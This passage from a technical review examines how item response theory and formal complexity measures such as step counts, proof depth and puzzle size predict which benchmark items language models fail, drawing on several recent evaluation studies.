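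Abilities are easier to estimate than difficulties because each ability is estimated from answers to many items. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) checks how well the fit with 17 models recovers known values. The estimated abilities correlated with the true ones at 0.999, and the estimated difficulties at about 0.90.

When only a few language models have been tested, extra parameters can make an IRT model's predictions worse. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) compares several IRT models fitted to the answers of nine language models, with a tenth of the answers held out. The IRT models with more parameters fitted the remaining answers better, but the one-parameter model predicted the held-out answers best in three of four categories. With 192 language models, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had enough data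 to reject the one-parameter model on all eight of their benchmarks. Item discriminations varied roughly tenfold within each benchmark.

### What this adds to a failure rate

If every model has answered every item, the Rasch model ranks items in the same order as their failure rates. Items solved by the same number of models get the same difficulty, regardless of which models solved them. Rasch difficulties are therefore no better than failure counts at predicting which items a given new model will fail, as measured by AUROC.

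IRT is more useful when models have answered different items. Suppose half of a group of strong models (θ = 2) fail one item, and half of a group of weak models (θ = −1) fail another. Both items have a failure rate of 50 percent, but their Rasch difficulties are 2 and −1.

An item response model can also separate items with equal failure rates if it allows discrimination to vary between items. *RIDE* describes two mathematics questions, each solved by 13 of 35 models. Four high-ability models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, solved the first question but failed the second, so the second got a difficulty of 0.778, compared with 0.599 for the first.

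This correction can raise or lower the estimated difficulty, b. When success depends only weakly on ability, the curve is flat, so the point where the chance of success is one half lies further along the ability scale. That point is further up for a question that most models fail, as in the *RIDE* example, and further down for one that most models solve. An easy question that strong models unexpectedly miss can therefore get a lower b than one they reliably solve.

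### Predicting missing answers

*Lost in Benchmarks?* tests how well missing answers can be predicted from the others. Zhou and colleagues collected answers from 12 models to 41,871 items in 11 benchmarks covering mathematics, code, science and general knowledge. Eight of the models were strong for their time, such as DeepSeek-V3, and four were weaker, such as Vicuna-7B. Zhou and colleagues used 60 percent of the answers for fitting, 20 percent for deciding when to stop fitting and 20 percent for testing.

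Two small neural networks estimated the parameters of the four-parameter model. One mapped each language model's identity to an ability, and the other mapped each item's identity to a difficulty, discrimination, guessing rate and ceiling. On the test answers, this method had an AUROC of 0.849, and about 80 percent of its predictions were correct. Conventional methods of fitting the same model had AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.73.

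The fitting method affected the predictions far more than the formula did. With the neural networks, the one-parameter version had an AUROC of 0.847, almost the same as the four-parameter version. The extra parameters may still be useful for describing items.

The result gives little evidence about new models, because Zhou and colleagues held out individual answers rather than whole models. On average, the fitting data included about seven of the 12 models' answers to each item. The AUROC also pools all the models, so part of it may come just from distinguishing strong models from weak ones.

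### Choosing the most informative items

Some answers are much more informative about a new model's ability than others. A strong model's correct answer to a very easy item reveals almost nothing. Fisher information measures how much an item helps to pin down a given ability. In the two-parameter model, it is

I(θ) = a² × P × (1 − P)

where P is the model's chance of success. The information is highest when P = 0.5, and it grows with the square of the discrimination. Information adds up over items, and the standard error of the estimated ability is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total. With a = 1, 100 items at P = 0.5 have a total information of 25 and a standard error of 0.2. If the items are 4 units too hard for the model, P is 0.018, the total is only 1.8 and the standard error is 0.75.

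Adaptive testing uses item information to choose items one at a time. The procedure starts with a provisional ability estimate, picks the item that gives the most information at that ability, records the answer, updates the estimate and repeats. The next item is usually harder after a correct answer and easier after a wrong one.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, tested this on models during training. They fitted a separate two-parameter item response model to each of six benchmarks, using results from 102 language models. They evaluated six other language models, with 2.8 to 65 billion parameters, at 61 to 94 checkpoints each. None of the 102 models was related to these six.

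To check whether the estimates held beyond one benchmark, they compared a model's rank on one test with its rank by accuracy on another test of the same capability, for example pairing ARC Challenge with MMLU. They also measured how much the estimates fluctuated from one training checkpoint to the next, relative to the overall change during training.

| Method | Items per benchmark | Average difference in rank | Variation between training points |
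|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on random items | 100 | 16.9 | 19.8 |
| IRT ability from random items | 100 | 10.6 | 17.8 |
| IRT ability from adaptive items | 100 | 8.7 | 6.1 |
| Accuracy on all items | All | 9.1 | 23.8 |

Switching from accuracy to IRT ability accounted for most of the improvement in ranks, and adaptive selection for most of the reduction in variation. A hundred well-chosen items did slightly better than the full benchmarks. This is good evidence that difficulties and discriminations fitted on some models can help measure the overall ability of others. But Hofmann and colleagues did not test how well the difficulties predicted which items each model would fail.

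Fisher information can also be used to build a fixed test. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou and colleagues ranked the stronger models by their scores on 1,000 high-information items and compared this ranking with one based on people's preferences. Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.90, compared with 0.24 when they used all the items. However, the comparison covers only seven models, which form 21 pairs. The selected items put one pair in the wrong order, and the full set put eight in the wrong order. Zhou and colleagues also used the same models' answers to determine which items were informative.

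### Predicting models outside the fit

Difficulty estimates can be tested directly by fitting them on some models and predicting the individual answers of others. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reports such a test for safety prompts in several languages. The IRT model's AUROC was 0.939 when randomly chosen answers were held out, but 0.834 when a whole family of models was held out. The lower figure is still much better than guessing, but the gap shows how much holding out random answers can overstate performance on new models. Results could differ for reasoning items, since a refusal depends on a developer's choices as well as on ability.

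For reasoning benchmarks, the evidence mostly concerns total scores. One method, P-IRT, fits an IRT model to earlier models' answers, then tests a new model on a small set of items. It estimates the new model's ability from those answers, keeping the item parameters fixed, and uses the IRT formula to predict the chance of success on each remaining item. A variant, GP-IRT, combines this prediction with a weighted average of the new model's actual answers. If the difficulties estimated from earlier models also hold for the new one, the predicted total should be close to the true total. Predicting a total is easier than predicting single answers, because errors on different items can cancel out.

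Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared these methods with averaging a new model's answers to a random sample. They used 19 benchmarks, including some for image recognition, with at least 84 models each. In one test they split the models at random, and in another they fitted the methods on the weakest half and predicted the scores of the top 30 percent. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, ran similar tests on seven language benchmarks and added a test that held out a whole model family. The table gives typical errors in percentage points. The two studies' figures aren't directly comparable, because the first reports the mean error and the second the root mean square error, which gives more weight to large errors.

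| Study | New models | GP-IRT | Average of random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 50 items | Similar to those in the fit | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 50 items | Stronger | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| Bowyer and colleagues, 10 percent of items | Similar to those in the fit | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Bowyer and colleagues, 10 percent of items | From a new family | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Bowyer and colleagues, 10 percent of items | Stronger | 4.3 | 3.8 |

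A new model family made little difference, but for stronger models GP-IRT did no better than the average of random items. Earlier models' answers were still of some use in AIPW, a method tested in both studies. It uses the random sample to estimate how the new model's answers relate to those of earlier models, then adjusts the sample's average. On stronger models, its error was 4.0 points in the first study and 3.6 in the second, slightly lower than the random sample's in both. Even with 200 items instead of 50, P-IRT's average error on stronger models was still 3.0 points in Zhang and colleagues' test, while the random sample's error fell to 2.0. Sampling noise shrinks with more items, so the remaining error probably comes from item parameters that don't suit the stronger models. One likely reason is that many of the hardest items had few or no correct answers in the weaker half, so their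 difficulty estimates depend largely on the prior.

IRT still worked better than most alternatives. Bowyer and colleagues recommend predicting total scores by regression for similar models, but that method's error rose from 1.9 to 11.4 points on stronger models. IRT's logistic curve at least describes what should happen beyond the range of the data, and GP-IRT also relies partly on the new model's actual answers.

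Leaving out the top 30 percent only roughly imitates the passage of time, because a weak model can be newer than a strong one. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) uses release dates instead. For each of 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1, it reports predictions based only on earlier models and one, five or ten of the new model's own benchmark scores. A few scores from the new model improved the predictions more than adding older models did. This supports testing a new model briefly before forecasting its performance. But the scores are for whole benchmarks, so the result doesn't show how well item difficulties estimated from older models rank the items for a new one.

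### One ability or several

A single number for ability implies that if one model is better than another at algebra, it is also better at logic puzzles. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) argues that we might expect this because nearly all language models first learn to predict internet text, and this shared training could largely determine their performance on very different tests.

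The data only partly support this. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a single factor explains about 56 percent of the variation in responses within the MMLU subject of college biology, but only 32 percent within formal logic, 32 percent within elementary mathematics, and 26 percent within abstract algebra. A single ability therefore seems to describe reasoning questions less well than questions that depend mostly on knowledge. Some of the difference could be noise, since models guess more on hard questions.

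Hofmann and colleagues found that fitting one ability across all six benchmarks could hide a decline on one of them. Amber-6.7B became less truthful during training, as measured by its accuracy on TruthfulQA, but its estimated ability rose because the fit gave more weight to TruthfulQA items that followed the general trend. Within a single benchmark, allowing two to five abilities didn't consistently improve the fit.

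*Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* instead places models and items on a shared map. A model is more likely to solve a nearby item than an equally difficult distant one. However, placing a new model on the map requires its answers to a varied set of items.

### Answers and models that are not independent

The fitting procedure treats a model's answers as independent once its ability is known. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that this assumption can fail even though language models don't remember one question when they answer the next. For example, some models may tend to drop a character from long rows, so a model that fails one maze is more likely to fail the others than another model of the same general ability.

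This makes the estimate look more precise than it is. In the earlier example, 100 well-matched items gave a standard error of 0.2. If those items were ten groups of ten near-identical problems, and a model solved either all or none of the problems in each group, they would give only as much information as ten items, and the standard error would be about 0.63. Computer-generated puzzles are especially prone to this because a program can easily produce hundreds of variants of one problem.

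Near-copies among the models can also distort an item's failure rate. Suppose one of ten different models solves an item, so the failure rate is 90 percent. If nine lightly modified versions of that model are added and also solve it, the failure rate drops to 47 percent. Public leaderboards contain many such versions, so Hofmann and colleagues excluded models that were fine-tuned, merged or distilled from others. Land and Bikel chose 114 models so that the correlation between any two models' answer patterns was below 0.8.

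### Items that look easy or hard for the wrong reason

A question can look easy because models have seen its answer. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, a multiple-choice question about Wilder Penfield's studies of memory had an estimated guessing rate of 0.75, three times what chance would give with four options. The question's text is available online, so contamination is a plausible explanation, though the wrong options may also have been easy to rule out. If the next model has also seen the answer, the low difficulty estimate will correctly predict success on this question, but it will be a misleading guide to how the model would do on a new question of the same kind.

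A wrong answer key has the opposite effect. The better a model is, the more often it gives the true answer and scores a zero. Land and Bikel searched for items with wrong keys among 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, including multiple-choice versions of the mathematics sets GSM8K and MATH. They fitted each item's curve twice, once assuming that an extremely strong model would always match the key, and once assuming that it never would. They considered an item suspicious if the second version fitted better.

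Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95 percent were mislabelled, leaving aside those with no single best answer. These verdicts could repeat the mistakes of several strong models, because they came mainly from GPT-5.4, which weighed those models' judgements. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) also cautions that a valid item can fit poorly with the rest of a test because it measures something different.

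In a simpler IRT model without a ceiling, an item with a wrong answer key appears to have high difficulty or low discrimination. Adaptive testing mostly avoids items with low discrimination. When Hofmann and colleagues used 100 MMLU items per test, random selection included 0.75 mislabelled items on average, while adaptive selection included 0.01.

Mislabelled items make empirical difficulty look better at predicting reasoning failure than it is. Strong models were marked wrong on these items before, and the next strong model probably will be too, so the prediction comes true even though the model's reasoning was correct. A formal count that correctly ranked such an item as easy would get no credit for it.

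### When the population changes

Difficulties can also become inaccurate when nothing is wrong with the items. This happens when some items become easier for new models much faster than others. A uniform improvement would matter little, because higher abilities would account for it. Suppose a puzzle that needs a lot of search has b = 2, and a long but simple copying task has b = 1. A new training method teaches models to search but doesn't make them more careful. For these models, the puzzle behaves as if b = 0, while the copying task stays at 1. The old difficulties now rank the two items in the wrong order, and no value of θ can correct that.

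The 3-SAT experiments of Hazra and colleagues suggest that something like this happened when models began writing out long reasoning. Difficulties fitted only to answers from GPT-4o and similar models would have ranked formulas partly by the share of variable assignments that satisfy them, which had little effect on DeepSeek R1's performance.

Reasoning models also made other methods based on earlier models less accurate. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether one can estimate a new model's ability from how it solves easy items. A language model acted as judge, comparing the new model's correct solutions with those of models from the previous half-year. On average, this worked much better than assuming that the new model was as able as the older ones. But judges based on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models, released in early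 2025. The study measured true ability with IRT and kept each item's difficulty fixed from one half-year to the next. This puts all the models on one scale only if the relative difficulty of the items stays the same.

Hofmann and colleagues recommend updating IRT models regularly with results from new language models. This is especially important for items that no earlier model solved, because they all start with the same maximum difficulty and an adaptive test of a stronger model will quickly move to them. Updating gives these items different difficulty estimates once some models begin to solve them, but that is too late to forecast how the first of those models would do.

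## Studies that compare the two measures on the same items

If the number of steps in a solution and the difficulty estimated from models' answers measured the same thing, they would rank items in the same order. A few studies report both measures for the same items, or compare one of them with human ratings. When every model has answered every item, Rasch difficulties (b) rank items in the same order as failure rates, so the rank correlation between step count and b also shows how well step count predicts the share of models that fail an item.

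### Thousands of models on six benchmarks

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* reports the largest comparison. The researchers fitted a separate Rasch model to each of six benchmarks, using existing results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. The table gives the main rank correlations they report between b and item features.

| Benchmark | Items | Models | Rank correlation with b |
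|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 1,170 | 5,611 | Weakly positive for all features |
| BBH (varied tasks that models found hard) | 5,250 | 4,354 | Question length 0.42 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 5,870 | Reasoning steps 0.49 |
| MATH (competition mathematics, hardest level only) | 1,324 | 4,437 | Answer length 0.56; reasoning steps −0.08 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects) | 12,032 | 4,359 | Answer length −0.28 |
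| MuSR (long stories, such as murder mysteries) | 756 | 4,433 | Answer length −0.13 |

The researchers chose the Rasch model after trying versions with more parameters. The four-parameter version gave mid-scale difficulty estimates to questions that no language model could answer, because a low ceiling on the probability of a correct answer can explain universal failure as well as high difficulty can.

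Refitting with a random quarter of the models gave almost the same ranking of items, with correlations of at least 0.998. About a thousand models are therefore enough for a stable ranking. But a random quarter contains the same mix of models as the whole, so this test can't show whether the ranking holds for a new kind of model.

Two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, provide a better test because their answers were not used in the fit. The researchers sorted each benchmark's items into ten equal groups by b, and the models' accuracy fell as b rose. Empirical difficulty therefore predicted new models' accuracy on known items, at least when averaged over groups of about 76 items (in MuSR) to 1,203 (in MMLU-Pro). The researchers did not report how well b predicted single answers, or run the same test with step counts. They also limited answers to 256 tokens, so the Qwen3 models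 may have failed some items only because their solutions were too long.

### Counts and human judgements

The researchers describe all their item features as human-based. Some are human judgements: school grade, experts' ratings of easy, medium or hard, and two scales for the kind of thinking a question requires (Bloom's taxonomy and Depth of Knowledge). But question length, answer length and number of reasoning steps are counts. The step count comes closest to formal complexity because it approximates proof length, although someone must first write a solution. Question length measures the size of the input. Answer length can approximate the amount of work when the answer is a worked solution, but a long multiple-choice option needn't take more reasoning than a short one.

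The researchers conclude that what makes a task difficult for models differs from what people consider hard. Their evidence supports this for school grades and expert ratings, which hardly correlated with b, but not for formal complexity, since the highest correlations all involve counts. The correlation of 0.49 in GSM8K is substantial for a crude step count on problems that need only a few steps. One of the easier problems takes two steps to find how many of Scotland's 220 castles are unmanned ruins if 40 percent are ruins and half of those are unmanned.

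The correlation of 0.56 between answer length and b in MATH is doubtful because it conflicts with a caption in the same paper. According to the caption, answer length consistently correlates negatively with b, and only reasoning steps in GSM8K and question length in BBH have moderate positive correlations.

Individual questions show how far b can depart from human judgement. One third-grade ARC question asks what happens to a rolling ball when it is pushed in the direction it is already moving. It is in the hardest tenth of the benchmark, and both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got it wrong. An eighth-grade question about the harm a dam can do is in the easiest tenth.

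A step count could miss some of these surprises too. A high-school question in the hardest tenth of MMLU-Pro asks for the smallest poll that gives a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence. The standard formula gives about 1,536.6, which the solver has to round up to 1,537, but 1,536 is also among the options. The calculation is short, and the likely mistake is rounding down in the last step.

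Wrong answer keys probably don't explain many of the high difficulties. When the researchers reviewed the hardest tenth of GSM8K, they found five mislabelled questions, less than 4 percent of the group.

The main experiment in the paper raises a different problem for b. The researchers fine-tuned seven Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one tenth of a benchmark at a time and tested them on the other nine tenths. Models improved most on items similar in difficulty to the ones they were trained on. The gains shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and accuracy sometimes fell below its level before training. For example, training on the hardest items in BBH made models worse on easy ones. A change in ability θ alone can't explain this pattern, so b may not predict how a model's failures will change after further training.

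### Machine-checked proofs

Step counts in GSM8K and MATH depend on how someone chose to write the solution. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* introduces ProofGrid, a benchmark that largely avoids this problem because its solutions are formal proofs that a program can check. ProofGrid has 15 tasks, including writing proofs, checking them and filling in gaps. The researchers tested 24 language models, from GPT-4o to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and fitted two-parameter IRT models to most of the tasks.

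One part of ProofGrid uses the following families of problems, several of which come from research on proof complexity.

| Family | What the proof has to establish |
|---|---|
| Pebbling | A target statement follows from a known one through a series of implications |
| Graph colouring | Three colours are too few to give linked points in a network different colours |
| Relativised pigeonhole | There are too few resting places or holes for every pigeon to reach its own hole |
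| Subset cardinality | No choice of links includes at least half of those at each point on the left and at most half of those at each point on the right |
| Tseitin formulas | The number of points with an odd number of selected links can't be odd |
| Counting | Objects can't be divided into groups of a size that doesn't divide their total |
| De Bruijn formulas | In a ring with an odd number of true-or-false statements, two neighbours must agree |

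Pebbling is by far the easiest family because the solver only has to work forward from what is known. One pebbling problem starts with A1 and asks for a proof of A8. Vampire, an automated theorem prover, produced a proof with a depth of 12, where depth is the length of the longest path from a premise to the final contradiction. GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Grok-4 all found the same direct proof, which has only eight steps and a depth of 7. A problem therefore has a fixed depth only when the models all check the same proof rather than write their own.

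The source of difficulty also differs between these tasks. In proof writing, success depended substantially on the problem's family. A language model that knew the trick for one Tseitin problem tended to solve others, while models that didn't know it tended to fail them all. The researchers therefore fitted a separate IRT model to each family. In proof checking, they consider the proof's length and the size of its formulas more important than the family. This makes sense because the checker verifies a list of small steps and doesn't have to find the idea behind them.

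The researchers also drew item maps, which show models and items on their shared scale. On the map for proof checking, most items lie between −0.45 and 0.49. The pebbling proof of depth 12 and o3-mini are both at about −0.2. The two hardest items, at 2.13 and 2.37, are De Bruijn proofs, and every model failed all the other De Bruijn proofs. These proofs grow only in proportion to the number of statements in the ring, but they nest assumptions inside one another, so the checker has to track which ones still apply.

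On the map for writing Tseitin proofs, by contrast, even the easiest item has a difficulty of about 0.5, well above the ability of 16 of the 24 models. A formal count could still rank the items for those 16 models, but nearly all 16 fail them.

Having only 24 models also limits how finely b can rank the hard items. On the map for another proof-writing task, more than 60 items lie in a narrow band around 2.1, between GPT-5.2 at 1.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 3.3. Most of these items were probably solved only by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Items with the same pattern of answers get the same b, even if their proofs differ greatly in length.

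ProofGrid comes close to comparing b with true formal measures, but its IRT analysis doesn't include a correlation or regression between b and proof length or depth. The judgement that length matters more than family in proof checking is therefore plausible but not quantified. The comparison should be easy because the researchers calculated the depth of every proof in that task and the map gives an approximate b for each item.

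### Comparisons with human ratings

*RIDE* compares b with ratings of how hard problems are for people. It uses 2,000 problems from DeepMath, a collection of difficult mathematics questions, and estimates difficulty from models' answers in several ways.

| Difficulty estimate | Rank correlation with human-rated difficulty |
|---|---|
| Failure rate among 35 models | 0.336 |
| IRT, 35 models | 0.336 |
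| IRT, 35 models and 400 simulated ones | 0.342 |
| IRT, 11 Qwen models | 0.284 |

The simulated models were sets of artificial answers that imitated patterns in the real ones. The researchers take the rise in agreement with human ratings, from 0.336 to 0.342, as evidence that the simulated models improved the IRT fit. However, the rise is tiny, and closer agreement with human ratings wouldn't show that b had become a better measure of difficulty for models.

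The drop to 0.284 with only Qwen models is larger, but its cause is unclear. Qwen models may share weaknesses that other models don't have. The drop may also come from using only 11 models, since any group that size gives a coarse estimate: the number of correct answers to an item can take only 12 values. A fit with 11 unrelated models would help separate these explanations.

The human ratings have weaknesses too. They follow a standard from Art of Problem Solving, a mathematics competition community, and researchers often use language models to apply it. The ratings in DeepMath may therefore partly reflect a model's judgement. They also predict average accuracy poorly. The rank correlation between the rated level and average accuracy over all problems at that level was −0.52, compared with −0.98 between the combined score and GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy in *Logical Phase Transitions*.

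GridPuzzles is a set of 274 grid puzzles in five sizes, each labelled easy, medium or hard by human judgement. Schrader, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *A Solver-in-the-Loop Framework for Improving LLMs on Answer Set Programming*, found that grid size, a formal measure, influenced performance more than the human-judged level did. A puzzle with m categories of n things each has (n!)^(m−1) candidate solutions, which ranges from 576 for three categories of four to about 373 million for four categories of six.

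This result comes from a single system rather than a response matrix. Schrader and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to translate the clues into code, which a conventional solver then ran, and the system solved about 24 percent of the puzzles. The solver made the deductions that people probably find difficult, so there was less reason to expect the human-judged level to matter than there would be for a model reasoning in words. Size mattered partly because the solver lacked the computing power for some of the largest puzzles. The result is therefore weak evidence that size would predict a language model's own reasoning failures better than human judgement does.

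### Why a weak correlation can mislead

A weak correlation between a count and b doesn't necessarily mean that the count has little to do with difficulty. The items may simply be too similar. The correlation of −0.08 between steps and b in MATH covers only Level 5, the hardest of its levels. Suppose steps and difficulty have a linear relationship with a correlation of r across a whole dataset, and the number of steps in the selected items has a standard deviation u times as large. If the selection is by number of steps, the correlation among the selected items is

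r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.5 and u = 0.5, this is about 0.28.

Selecting items by their rated level can turn a positive correlation negative, which a narrow range of steps can't do. Suppose people rate a problem as Level 5 if it either has a long solution or needs an unusual idea. Within Level 5, the problems with short solutions will mostly be those that need an unusual idea. If those are at least as hard for models as the long ones, b will stay flat or fall as the number of steps rises. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation for MATH, but the same effect could appear in any benchmark whose makers kept only hard items.

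The counts can also be noisy. *Automatic Curriculum Expert Iteration for Reliable LLM Reasoning* (2024) notes that the steps in MATH solutions are not standardised, so one author may write as a single step what another writes as three. It still reports a correlation of 0.349 between the number of reasoning steps and difficulty for a language model. The study used problems from across the difficulty levels of MATH and probably counted steps in a model's own solutions. Either difference could explain the contrast with −0.08.

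Noise in either measure can weaken the correlation between them. If half of the variation in step counts comes from differences in writing style, and b is exact, a true correlation of 0.7 shrinks to 0.7 × √0.5, or about 0.49. This happens to match the figure for GSM8K, although nobody has established how noisy its step counts are. The noise in b should be small when it is estimated from thousands of models and larger with the 24 in ProofGrid.

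*RIDE* objects to counting steps because a model may take a shortcut around the expected steps, and because the count ignores how hard the arithmetic is.

Finally, a dataset may mix topics that differ in what counts as a step. In this invented example, items with more steps are always more difficult than items with fewer steps in the same topic.

| | Algebra 1 | Algebra 2 | Algebra 3 | Geometry 1 | Geometry 2 | Geometry 3 |
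|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 4 | 6 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| b | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The rank correlation is 1 in algebra and 1 in geometry, but −0.26 over all six items, because the geometry problems are shorter and harder. MATH mixes algebra, geometry, number theory and probability, so the correlations within each subject could be stronger than the overall correlation.

Mixing tasks can also create a correlation. BBH combines many tasks, including evaluating short logical expressions. One such item, "(not True) and True and False", is in the easiest tenth. If tasks with longer questions are harder for other reasons, question length will correlate with b even if it makes no difference within any single task. The correlation of 0.42 for BBH therefore doesn't show that lengthening a question makes models fail.

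Computer-generated problems from a single family would avoid most of these issues, because a program can count steps consistently and cover a wide range. Yet no published study appears to have regressed IRT difficulty on proof depth, solver conflicts or similar measures for such problems. The results of the closest study, *Pencil Puzzle Bench*, correspond to correlations with difficulty of about 0.62 for solution compressibility and 0.30 for the number of moves. But it mixed 20 kinds of puzzle, so differences between kinds could have raised or lowered both figures.

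## Experiments that change the wording or the rules of a known problem

When a formal count fails to predict which items models get wrong, the count may be noisy, or the failures may be caused by something other than the problem's structure. An obvious possibility is how familiar the model is with the problem. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that unfamiliarity explained why models failed short River Crossing puzzles, but they did not test this.

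One way to test formal complexity as a predictor of failure is to keep a problem's structure and change its words. Suppose the three drinks in the three-house puzzle become three metals. The new puzzle still has 216 candidate grids, the same ten-step proof and no conflicts, so it scores the same on every formal measure. If models fail it far more often than the original, some of those failures have a cause that formal complexity doesn't measure.

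Evidence against formal complexity as a predictor of failure is stronger when models fail a simpler version of a problem more often than when they fail one with the same structure more often. If the structure is the same, a small unintended difference, such as an ambiguous clue, may explain the result. If the edited version is much simpler, whatever makes models fail must outweigh the advantage of the simpler structure. The complexity count also ranks the two versions in the wrong order, which no rescaling can fix.

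It isn't always clear whether two problems have the same structure. *Reliable isomorphic physics problem generation with large language models* (2026) cites a strict definition by Simon and Hayes, under which the successive situations in the two problems must correspond one to one. Many researchers now say that two problems have the same structure if they need the same principles. But this is how an expert sees them, and a novice who relies on surface features may think they are unrelated.

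### Famous puzzles with the difficulty removed

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) collected 97 well-known puzzles for *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* and edited each by hand, changing as little text as possible, until the answer was obvious. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third. The solver has to work out whether they could all end up the same colour.

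Each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the third by 2, so the difference between any two counts stays the same or changes by 3. If only one colour remains, the other two counts are both 0, so they must have differed by a multiple of 3 at the start. The starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, so the answer is no. Malek and colleagues changed the 13 to 15, which makes the answer yes, because the 15 purple and 15 yellow chameleons can pair off and all turn maroon.

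Ten models averaged 80 percent on the original puzzles and 44 percent on the trivial versions. Every model did worse on the trivial versions, and the gap ranged from 13 points (o3) to 62 points (Gemini 1.5 Pro).

The models might be bad at the trivial problems for some other reason. To check, the researchers made a third version of 64 puzzles with simple answers, keeping the trivial logic but changing the setting. The chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, who switch to the third team when they meet a rival.

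| Accuracy (%) | Original | Trivial | Trivial, new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67 | 53 | 70 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67 | 55 | 63 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66 | 36 | 48 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52 | 41 | 50 |

All nine models did better with the new setting, which recovered about two thirds of the average gap between original and trivial puzzles. Some of the recovery could be due to clearer text, because language models drafted the new versions before the researchers checked them. The scoring must also have differed from that of the full set, because o3 made 12 errors on all 97 originals but about 17 on these 64.

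The written solutions are more direct evidence that memory of the originals caused the failures. Four annotators looked for assumptions or steps that belonged to the original puzzle. For the eight models that showed their reasoning, such material appeared in 73 to 91 percent of the wrong answers to the trivial puzzles. It also appeared in some correct answers. For example, o1 correctly answered yes to the edited chameleon puzzle, but only by luck. It reused the original argument about multiples of 3 and found no contradiction, but that argument can only prove that something is impossible.

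Wording also matters in problems that no model has seen before. Malek and colleagues generated logic formulas and asked models to pick the correct negation from four options. The names in the formulas were single letters, words about films or random strings of 20 characters. DeepSeek R1 scored below chance on the shallowest formulas, which suggests a problem with the test, so the averages here exclude it. The other six models averaged 90 percent at depth 4 with either letters or random strings. With letters, they averaged 81 percent at depth 8 and 63 percent at depth 12, compared with 70 and 55 percent with random strings. Depth alone would not predict these differences, although the samples were small and long strings are harder to copy as well as less familiar.

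### Disguising the zebra puzzle

Familiarity can also make a hard problem look easy. *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning* (Beyer and Reed, 2025) uses two famous puzzles about five houses, the Zebra puzzle and the Einstein puzzle. Its benchmark, Mystery-Zebra, includes 19 rewritten versions of each, all with the same logical structure as the original. One version only makes the phrasing uniform. Others replace one to five of the categories, for example turning drinks into hobbies, or keep the categories and replace every item, so that yellow becomes azure.

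GPT-4o filled in the original Einstein puzzle almost perfectly. Its score fell as more categories were replaced, and with all five replaced it got about 20 percent of cells right, no better than random placement. Replacing every item with another from the same category, such as yellow with azure, lowered the score just as much. DeepSeek R1 stayed accurate with two new categories, but its accuracy dropped with more. In the puzzles it got wrong, all its mistakes were in the changed rows. The clues link the rows, so a model working from the clues would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

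All versions have (5!)^5 candidate grids, or about 2.5 × 10^10. That would put them in the top size group of ZebraLogic, where GPT-4o solved 0.5 percent of puzzles. The formal count therefore predicted GPT-4o's performance on the disguised puzzles well, but it could not predict the model's success on the famous version. A response matrix containing only the famous version would have made this kind of puzzle look easy.

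The second part of Mystery-Zebra has 4,250 new puzzles in 42 sizes, with one to seven categories and two to seven items in each category. The puzzles are also divided into 12 difficulty levels based on how informative the clues are. Low levels use clues that fix a relation exactly. Higher levels add looser clues, such as "A is somewhere to the right of B", or clues with alternatives.

Across six open-weight models, the share of correct cells correlated at −0.70 with the number of items per category, −0.22 with the number of categories and −0.17 with the clue level. Beyer and Reed conclude that performance depends mainly on the number of items. But when each category has n items, guessing gets one cell in n right on average, so the expected score from guessing falls from 50 percent with two items to 14 percent with seven. Those expected scores alone correlate at −0.94 with n. For Mistral 7B,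 which rarely beat guessing, the correlation between score and number of items was −0.71.

Puzzle size still matters after accounting for guessing. With seven categories, Llama 3.3 70B got 85 percent of cells right when there were two items per category, 35 points above guessing. With seven items per category, it got 19 percent, only 5 points above guessing. The effect of clue level is harder to judge because some clues need larger grids. For example, scores dipped at level 2, which introduces clues that place one item between two others. These clues need at least three positions, so the dip may only reflect the absence of the smallest puzzles.

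### Small changes to the rules

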